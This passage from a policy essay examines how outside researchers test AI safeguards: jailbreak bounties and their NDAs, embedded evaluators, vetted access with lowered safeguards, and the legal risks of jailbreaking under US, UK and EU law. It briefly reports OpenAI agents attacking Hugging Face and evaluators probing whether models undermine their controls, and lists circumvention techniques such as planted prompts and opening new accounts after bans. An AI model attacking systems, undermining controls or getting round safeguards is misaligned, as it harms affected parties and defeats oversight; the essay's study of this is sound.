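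Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly object that if testers can't report even that a flaw existed, governments and customers can't find out how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them. In software security, by contrast, researchers traditionally accepted an embargo of a few months and then published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who have documented how NDAs in bug bounties are eroding that custom, so AI companies seem to have copied a practice that security researchers were already complaining about.

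An NDA is a bigger problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that these agreements don't clearly allow a researcher who reports a flaw to one company to warn another. The agreement binds the researcher, but Anthropic's terms leave the company free to share what it receives. They also note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and its other members to exchange information about such flaws. A warning can therefore reach other companies if the first company passes it on. Outsiders can't check whether that happens, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public figures on how much the members use the arrangement.

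They would narrow NDAs but keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed, and they could tell governments and other affected developers without waiting for consent. This seems right, because most of what researchers could publish would embarrass the company without helping an attacker. The rule would be hard to apply to techniques so simple that even a general description reveals how to use them.

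Their essay includes no reply from either company. Anthropic says in its terms that its NDA is meant to protect "Program confidentiality", which doesn't explain why the protection should outlast the flaw. But the company requires no NDA in its separate channel for cyber jailbreaks.

NDAs may also deter some capable testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News commenter who was interested in the GPT-5.5 round but thought an NDA "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of how many capable testers stay away.

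Signing could prevent Bos from publishing the workshop paper. She discovered her framing on an open-weight model, before she had any agreement with a provider, but Anthropic's ban on disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities" has no stated exception for earlier discoveries. The framing also works on a second company's model, and she might lose the right to warn that company. Before signing, she should ask for written confirmation that she may still disclose what she already knows.

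### How independent invited testers are

Harrington and Vermeulen distinguish "second party" research, which the developer authorizes and facilitates, from "third party" research, which is fully independent of the developer. By that definition, all bounty participants and contracted red teamers are second parties. A bounty brings in outsiders to attack the system, but the company still controls the test and judges the results.

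Bounty participants are paid for breaking the safeguard, so they have no financial reason to go easy on it. A contracted firm is paid whatever it finds and may want the next contract, so it may be reluctant to displease its client. But Gleave has publicly criticized OpenAI's NDA while FAR.AI tests OpenAI's models, so a contract doesn't always stop a tester from criticizing its client. FAR.AI also works for governments, though, and a firm with one large customer might be more careful about criticizing it.

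The company's control over publication probably distorts the public record more. Suppose that half of all red-teaming rounds go well for the company, and that it publishes every good result but only one bad result in five. Then 83% of published results would be good, even if every tester were honest. This problem arises whenever a company can decide whether to publish after seeing the results. The company could solve much of it by announcing each round in advance and committing to publish the number of participants, the hours spent and the outcome.

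### What embedded evaluators would change

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside testers much greater access. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and public worry about AI was growing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly matched the pledge and spoke of "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

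The argument for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place it runs a model, and outsiders can't learn this by prompting the model.

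OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose the research nonprofit Transluce; Goodfire, a company that analyzes models' internal workings; and Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

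Apollo's access is narrower than an employee's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers agreed claims, models and periods, and that Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorized. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

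Staff may hesitate to talk anyway. OpenAI said it fired three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

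Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems correct based on the published terms. Anthropic may have gone further. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access, though a single news report is weak evidence.

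The publication terms are the most relevant to the dispute about NDAs. As Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Together, these terms are close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for bounties. OpenAI has therefore agreed to give people who see its unreleased models and training data more freedom to publish than its bounty terms give people who send prompts to a released product.

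Embedding will help less with testing safeguards against outside users. OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use, and mostly test whether the models themselves misbehave. An embedded team with the right access could check how many jailbreaks bounty participants have reported, how the company graded them and how long the fixes took. None of the four assessments, as OpenAI has described them, includes these checks.

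## Vetted access to models with fewer safeguards

Bounties and red-teaming contracts let people attack a safeguard, whereas vetted access lowers it for users the provider has checked, so they have little left to circumvent.

### What lowered safeguards can show

Vetted access mainly serves security and biology researchers, because safeguards often block their legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's public models "block most cyber work" to limit misuse.

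Anthropic measured how much difference vetting makes by running Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten challenges that require planning and carrying out a multistage cyber operation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The safeguards for ordinary customers stopped the model at the first prompt in all 50 attempts. Those for the lowest vetted tier stopped it at some point in 46 attempts, and it succeeded in the other four. Those for the middle tier never stopped it, and it completed 34 attempts (68%). Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives almost the same score, 67.6%, for Opus 5.5 with no safeguards, so on this benchmark at least, the middle tier is close to having no cyber safeguards.

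These figures come from plain requests, so they don't show whether a jailbreak would get through. Vetted users won't discover such weaknesses in their work, because the provider has already removed the safeguards they would otherwise have to bypass. The American and British government testers who attacked Anthropic's classifiers found some both before and after release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

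Vetted access can give safeguard researchers a baseline for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues grade jailbroken answers against those of a model without safeguards, which requires someone to run that model. Researchers still need separate permission to attack the protected version.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic had rules for such exceptions before it had a public program. In 2025 its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, required it to establish criteria for sharing a model with reduced safeguards with trusted users. The company also had to show that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, gave equivalent assurance. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with classifiers meant to block help with biological and similar weapons, it provided for vetted customers to use the model without those classifiers.

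In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations a powerful unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their software for flaws. It added about 150 more in June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026). A separate Cyber Verification Program lowered safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged the two into one program with three tiers. The table is based on its help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

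| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on computer systems, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
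| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or other government photo ID, describes their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a company's in-house team must prove that the company has a serious security program, for example with a recognized certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and give evidence of its skill, such as professional certifications or conference talks. A testing firm can qualify with one recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such a credit needs a business registration at least a year old, two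 certified testers, and a redacted report or client reference.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems and must explain what they can't do in the tier below. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

All three tiers change only the cyber safeguards, so the biology safeguards stay in place. Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data in every tier. Anthropic (2026) also told one participant by email in September that ransomware development stays blocked regardless of a user's status. The usage policy still applies in full, including its ban on bypassing guardrails.

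In exchange, participants accept closer monitoring. Anthropic requires them to let it retain their data, and by default human reviewers check what its automated systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for the most capable models can keep it. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. The retention rule was stricter before the merger, when the early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded any organisation whose data the company did not retain.

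Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but the help page doesn't describe a way to appeal. A participant who thinks a classifier has wrongly blocked approved work can report it to Anthropic through a form, according to the September email.

Glasswing offers the best evidence that vetted access does some good. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, and nobody has published an estimate of how many they would have found with the safeguards on. That comparison matters more now that Anthropic lets the public use its Fable 5.1 model to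 discover vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic also applies vetting to whole releases. In June 2026 it released one new model in two forms and reported on the model's abilities and risks in a joint system card (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had what Anthropic calls "relevant safeguards lifted" and went only to vetted users. Anthropic released versions 5.1 and 5.2 in the same way.

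The two versions share the same underlying model, so comparing them shows how much the safeguards reduce performance for legitimate users. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Most scientists would hardly notice the difference, but a virologist might. According to IntuitionLabs, a vendor that writes about AI for the life sciences, Fable 5.1 sends biology requests to an older model when they fall into a category Anthropic considers dual-use, which includes virology, toxicology and molecular design.

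Anthropic deliberately made the first biology classifier for Fable 5 very broad. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August 2026 cut interventions by about 85%, according to IntuitionLabs. A large share of the people who needed an exemption in June therefore probably no longer needed one by September, even though nobody had vetted them.

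Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The program was invite-only in early September 2026. Life sciences researchers can now apply, according to the Mythos 5.2 page, but the page gives no eligibility criteria. Mythos users must accept 30 days of data retention by default, and the interim exception on that page covers only customers in the cyber program.

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is harder for outsiders to enter. OpenAI admits "select institutions" that already have service agreements with it, after considering their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. Admitted users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponization, applies its usage policies and monitors for abuse. To get an application form, researchers have to contact their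 institution's account representative at OpenAI, so those whose institution has no representative can't apply.

### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for users willing to verify more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Users in the higher tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refuses fewer security tasks. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* gives an example of a task it can be used for, analyzing a compiled program for malware without its source code.

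OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak Access and divides it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* tells approved individuals to check their subscription plan, their identity verification and their account security, including hardware security keys. The keys make it harder for a criminal who can't pass the identity check to steal the account of someone who has passed it. Anthropic's rule that access credentials must expire within seven days also guards against this kind of theft.

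OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that approval is not automatic and depends on factors such as identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor favours people who protect many others, such as a maintainer of widely used software, over someone securing a single clinic. An organisation's answers on the application form become part of its contract with OpenAI, which makes a false claim about its purpose riskier.

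Applicants who fail the automated check can have trouble finding out why. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports passing the identity check but still being told the account was ineligible. Support staff replied that they could not escalate the case or determine what was wrong. The same user says Anthropic verified them instantly. Alenezi, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a post on the same forum, reports that the passport check kept looping, although he works as a certified bug bounty hunter. By contrast, AppSec Santa (2026) describes an approval from Anthropic that took three hours. These are individual stories, and people with complaints are more likely to post, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many applicants it turns away.

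### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house tests on the other's public models, looking for tendencies such as flattering users or helping with misuse. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its own models, such as filters, that would have interrupted the other's tests.

They published their findings on August 27, 2025. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini models, and declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse much more readily than Claude did, though it judged o3 to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models.

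Because the companies had relaxed external safeguards, the jailbreak results mostly concern refusal training, not the full products customers used. The exercise shows that a provider can lower safeguards for an outside critic and let the critic publish. But these companies were rivals testing each other's models, which gave each a reason to be fair that it wouldn't have with a university group. They described the arrangement in general terms and appear not to have published the agreement, so it is unclear whether either could have vetoed the other's report.

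The exemption was also narrow. Around the start of August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaching its terms, but said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

### Who gets in, and who decides

In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said Glasswing was a good move but questioned whether AI companies should "set the terms of the partnerships and invite people in". She also doubted how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit.

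The published requirements partly support the complaint about size. Red Team Access requires background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic, which a bank already has and a three-person firm may not. Individuals can't apply for it, however skilled they are. But Anthropic created a separate route for small testing firms, and universities and individual researchers can apply for Defense Access.

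Access also depends on nationality, though it's hard to say how much. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* cites a Financial Times list of 14 countries in Glasswing's second group, almost all of them close US allies. Anthropic declined to confirm the countries or name the organisations. After US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, the company announced that it had restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

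In an earlier October 2026 version of the cyber program's help page, Anthropic said that it considered an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. It also said that it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The later version omits both considerations. Anthropic may well still apply them, in which case rejected applicants are now less likely to work out why they were rejected.

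The companies defend vetting by arguing that the text of a request doesn't show whether the sender is a defender or an attacker. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI argues that the risk depends on who is using a model and how, as well as on what the model can do. Anthropic, for example, said it had blocked researchers who disguised both their location and the purpose of possible bioweapons work, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that a single request in biology can look legitimate.

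The case for checking people is strong. If one in 100 people who ask for a working exploit means harm, and vetting admits 95% of the honest applicants and 5% of the harmful ones, only about one in 1,900 of those admitted means harm. But if the provider also turned away half of the honest applicants because they lacked an impressive employer, just as many harmful users would get in. Stricter requirements improve safety only when harmful applicants are less able to meet them than honest ones.

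A provider that admits an attacker may face a scandal, but one that rejects an honest researcher in Nairobi loses one subscription and probably never hears about it. So providers will tend to reject too many people and to rely on easily checked signals, such as affiliation with a well-known institution. Publishing refusal rates by country and type of applicant would show whether this is happening. An independent appeal, like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for bounties, would help people who were wrongly rejected.

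### Why AI safety research falls outside these programs

None of these programs covers AI safety research as such. "Red teaming" in Anthropic's cyber program means attacking computer systems with Claude's help, and does not include permission to attack Claude itself. In June 2026, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would prioritize "safety testers" in future expansions, but the October tiers have no category for them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government institutes for evaluation, according to IT Digest. That is closer to safety research, but few others can expect the same treatment.

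Some work falls between security research and the study of models themselves. In *Congnitive Diversion Research in Adversarial Intelligence*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a researcher asked whether trusted access would let him study how models behave when they attack a deliberately deceptive network that he owns. He wants to learn about the model, but the network makes this look like security work and could plausibly qualify him for access. A researcher who studies refusals, with no network involved, has nothing comparable to cite in an application.

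This gap follows from how the programs establish purpose. A security tester can show that a hospital or a bank has authorized the test, but only Anthropic could authorize a test of Claude's safeguards.

Bos would gain little from these programs. Anthropic's cyber program would not change the safeguards she studies. OpenAI's life science program might cover some of her chemistry, if her university has a service agreement and OpenAI is satisfied with the university's biosafety controls. But if OpenAI let her in, the model would probably answer her ten textbook questions even without her framing, so she could not learn whether the framing still works on everyone else's account.

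## The law, and what a provider's permission cannot cover

Breaking a provider's usage policy is a breach of contract, which is not in itself a crime. To win damages, the provider would normally have to prove that the breach caused it a loss, and Bos's thirteen textbook answers cost it almost nothing. Breaking a statute is more serious because prosecutors can act whether or not the provider complains, and some statutes also let other people sue.

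Permission from the provider removes the risk of breaching its contract. Whether it also removes other legal risks depends on whom each law protects. The table shows how this applies under US law.

| Source of risk | Who can act | What the provider's permission does |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | The provider | Removes the risk within the agreed scope |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Federal prosecutors, and anyone with a large enough loss | Removes the risk for the provider's own computers |
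| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Anyone injured, and federal prosecutors if the tester acted willfully and for gain | Removes the risk for works whose copyright the provider owns |
| Laws against child sexual abuse material | Federal and state prosecutors | Nothing |
| Laws against intrusion, when a test reaches someone else's system | That system's owner, and prosecutors | Nothing |

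### Whether a prompt can be computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. It criminalizes obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Victims can also sue, but in most cases only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

Someone with a paid account is authorized to use the chatbot, so the dispute is about whether a jailbreak exceeds that authorization. The act defines exceeding access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Some courts used to read this as covering anyone who used a computer for a forbidden purpose, which meant that a user who broke a website's terms could be a criminal.

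The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. By six votes to three, the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the database was open to him and his improper purpose made no difference. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down.

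*Van Buren* helps people who jailbreak a chatbot through their own accounts, because they are authorized to send prompts and read the answers. The jailbreak changes what the model writes, but it doesn't get the user into a part of the computer that the provider had closed. The model composes each answer on request, so the user isn't opening a restricted folder where the forbidden answer was stored.

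A prosecutor could reply that a safety classifier is a gate, because it blocks certain answers by technical means, and that a blocked answer is information the user was not entitled to obtain. The Supreme Court left some room for this argument when it declined, in a footnote, to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies count too. The argument still seems the weaker one for ordinary jailbreaks, because it treats text that did not exist until the user asked for it as information the provider had locked away. It is much stronger when a prompt extracts something already stored on the provider's computers, such as source code or another customer's data.

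One lawsuit comes close to testing this. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search engine for doctors, sued its rival Doximity in June 2025. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, the complaint alleged that Doximity's engineers posed as doctors and used prompts to make the system reveal proprietary code. OpenEvidence later dropped its trade secret claims, but a federal judge in Massachusetts let its computer fraud and breach of contract claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access*.

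That ruling should worry some testers, though not Bos very much. At such an early stage, judges generally assume that the allegations are true and ask only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Doximity's engineers also allegedly lied about their identities to gain access and sought code that already existed, while Bos used her own name and got school-level chemistry. Pathway Medical, the defendant in a similar suit, had argued that the CFAA does not apply to public websites. That suit won't settle the question either, because OpenEvidence dropped it in October 2025 after Doximity bought Pathway, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports.

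The legal risk rises sharply once a provider tells someone to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, but that Power Ventures did violate it by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had expressly revoked its permission. The case predates *Van Buren* but is consistent with it, because someone whose permission has been revoked is no longer entitled to access the system. Bos has only been warned, and her account is still open. If the provider closed it and she opened another to finish her experiment, her legal position would be much weaker.

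### The Justice Department's charging policy

The policy that the Justice Department adopted in May 2022 gives testers two separate protections from federal charges under the CFAA.

The better known one covers good-faith security research. The department defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to promote the security or safety of that kind of device or service and its users. Claiming to do research is not enough, so someone who finds a flaw in order to extort money from the owner gets no protection.

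Whether this covers AI safety testing depends on what counts as a security flaw. A jailbreak that gets weapons instructions past a classifier probably counts, because it defeats a protective measure and fixing it makes the service safer. A study of whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women probably falls outside the definition, although it may matter just as much to the chatbot's users. Much AI research falls between these two. The policy was written with conventional software in mind and does not mention AI models.

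The other protection gets less attention but is more useful to AI researchers. Under it, prosecutors should not bring a case for exceeding authorized access merely because the defendant broke a website's terms of service. The defendant's work need not be security research, or research at all, so the protection covers the medical study as well as the jailbreak, provided the researcher used an account that was open to her.

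Both protections are weaker than a statute. The policy guides federal prosecutors, but the department can change it without approval from Congress, and it does not bind state prosecutors. It also does not stop a company from suing, and academics and small nonprofits may worry more about a lawsuit than an indictment.

### Whether a safeguard is a copyright lock

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) dates from 1998, when publishers and film studios feared that people would break the encryption on digital copies. It forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software is also a copyrighted work, so security researchers who bypass a lock on a program can violate Section 1201 even if they never copy the program for anyone. A company can sue over a violation, but a prosecutor must prove that the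 person acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

To apply this to a jailbreak, a provider would have to identify the copyrighted work and show that its safeguard controls access to that work. The model and its answer are candidates, but both look weak. A customer already has permission to use the model, and a jailbreak doesn't deliver a copy of its software. The answer doesn't exist until the model writes it, and the provider may not own any copyright in it.

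The nearest comparison is recent rulings on automated copying of websites. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes a New York federal judge's decision that a crawler does not circumvent anything by ignoring robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site's operator wants crawlers to avoid. By contrast, *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (Loeb & Loeb, 2026) reports that the court in Reddit's case against the data company SerpApi treated SearchGuard, a system that blocks access to content, as an access control.

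The usage policy is like a robots.txt file, since both state restrictions without enforcing them. A classifier that blocks an answer is more like SearchGuard. But SearchGuard restricted access to material that people had already written, and a jailbreak case would usually involve no such material.

The court also let Reddit pursue a claim under a part of Section 1201 that bans trafficking in circumvention tools. If a court decided that jailbreaking a chatbot was circumvention, people who distribute jailbreaking software could face the same kind of claim even if they had never used the software themselves.

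### The 2024 petition for an AI research exemption

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention. The Register of Copyrights, who runs the office, makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress issues the rule. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* notes that security researchers won an exemption this way in 2015.

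Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for AI research in the triennial rulemaking that ended in 2024. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), he wanted researchers to be allowed to circumvent access controls on generative AI platforms to study biases built into them, and to share their findings and methods. Opponents replied that the petition's supporters had not met their burden of proof and, for example, had not shown that the conduct did not infringe copyright.

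In August 2024, the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for security research, met the Copyright Office with academics represented by Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre. Their memorandum, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024), supports an exemption for good-faith research into whether AI is trustworthy, "not limited to security or safety". That exemption would have covered research into discrimination and inaccuracy, which the existing one probably leaves out.

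The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote to the office in favour of specific protection for AI research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian followed her recommendation in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), the final rule that took effect on October 28. Perlmutter acknowledged that the research mattered but thought Congress or another agency was better placed to protect it. Her main reason was that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from Section 1201.

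Supporters of the petition found something to like in that reasoning. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, point out that the office declined to exempt three common techniques partly because it did not consider them violations in the first place:

- using jailbreak prompts, or planted text, to get past a model's guardrails
- opening new accounts after a provider has banned or suspended the old one
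- getting around limits on how many requests a user can send in a given time

A researcher who gets a letter threatening a lawsuit under Section 1201 can now cite the office's analysis in reply. Geiger represented the Hacking Policy Council at the August meeting, so he had an interest in presenting the result as a success. But he and Chopra also concede that researchers got no exemption and that some research still carries legal risk. Breaking encryption to study an AI system for purposes other than security probably still violates Section 1201. That could affect someone who wants to examine an encrypted model in a phone or a car for bias.

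"Partial win" seems fair, although courts don't have to adopt the office's view of the statute. An exemption would also have achieved less than its supporters may have hoped, because it would have applied only to Section 1201. Providers could still have banned researchers for breaking their terms or sued them under the CFAA. The Librarian also cannot grant exemptions from the ban on trafficking in circumvention tools.

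Opening a new account after a ban, the second technique on the list, may not violate Section 1201, but it can still breach the provider's terms. After *Power Ventures*, it is also the step most likely to turn a contract dispute into a CFAA case.

### The next round, due in 2027

The next round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions were due by August 24, 2026, and on October 28 the office sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Its overview names only one, on repairing computer programs, so readers would need the October notice to see whether AI research is among the other nine. Supporters must file their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. Final replies are due by March 22. The new exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

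The exemption for conventional security research looks likely to be renewed. Blaze and Bellovin requested renewal in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices.

### Protections in Europe, Britain and the American states

The EU comes closest to explicitly protecting AI safety testing. The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. In its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to give independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards, and to publish the criteria for choosing evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate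 against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for their testing or for publishing what they find.

The promise applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats, and if they follow the company's disclosure procedure. These conditions are close to those Longpre proposed in 2024.

Bos would benefit only if a signatory had accepted her as an evaluator, because the promise follows the provision on access and most naturally covers people who are given access. The AI Act itself requires providers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, but that duty does not give outsiders permission to do the testing.

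Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids unauthorized access to programs or data, and whether access is authorized depends mainly on the consent of whoever is entitled to control it. Parliament included no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one for people who find and report vulnerabilities. Like the American charging policy, such a defence would raise the question of whether a chatbot that gives a harmful answer has a vulnerability. British judges also don't have to follow *Van Buren*, so testers in Britain can rely on it less than testers in the United States can.

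American states also have computer crime laws, which the federal charging policy doesn't affect. Washington State's is unusually permissive. Since 2016, its definition of access "without authorization" has excluded "white hat security research". Under the same definition, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough to make access unauthorized. These provisions would protect a good deal of AI testing.

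California's SB 53, one of the newer state laws on advanced AI, was signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report dangers. Those protections would not help Bos, an outside researcher who is not an employee. The required disclosures will probably give researchers more to check, but the law has no safe harbor for people who test whether the developers' safety measures work.

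### Testing for child sexual abuse material

The laws discussed so far all depend at least partly on consent, but the laws against child sexual abuse material do not, because they protect children and no company can consent on a child's behalf.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that possessing or creating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, so red teaming a model with it is illegal too, "even simulated". This restricts the company's own staff as much as outsiders. OpenAI accepts that the ban protects children but says the ban makes it harder to test the safeguards thoroughly.

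To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails on fewer than one request in 100, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure. Here, every failure would create illegal material, and federal law also punishes attempts, so a tester who was better at finding failures might commit more crimes. Testers in chemistry and biology solve a similar problem by asking harmless substitute questions, but nobody can be sure that a safeguard that stops a harmless substitute would also stop the real request.

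The law on simulated images is somewhat less clear than OpenAI's summary. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on virtual images that involve no real child. Congress responded with narrower laws that cover computer-generated images indistinguishable from real ones, and obscene images even if they are obviously artificial. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of privately possessing obscene AI-generated images but let the charge of producing them stand, and the government appealed. None of this gives testers a usable exemption, because they would be producing images and could not know in advance what the model would make.

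Federal law has a narrow defence for someone who has one or two such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. It applies to possession, so it may help a researcher who comes across an image by accident while testing something else, but it would not excuse an experiment designed to produce one.

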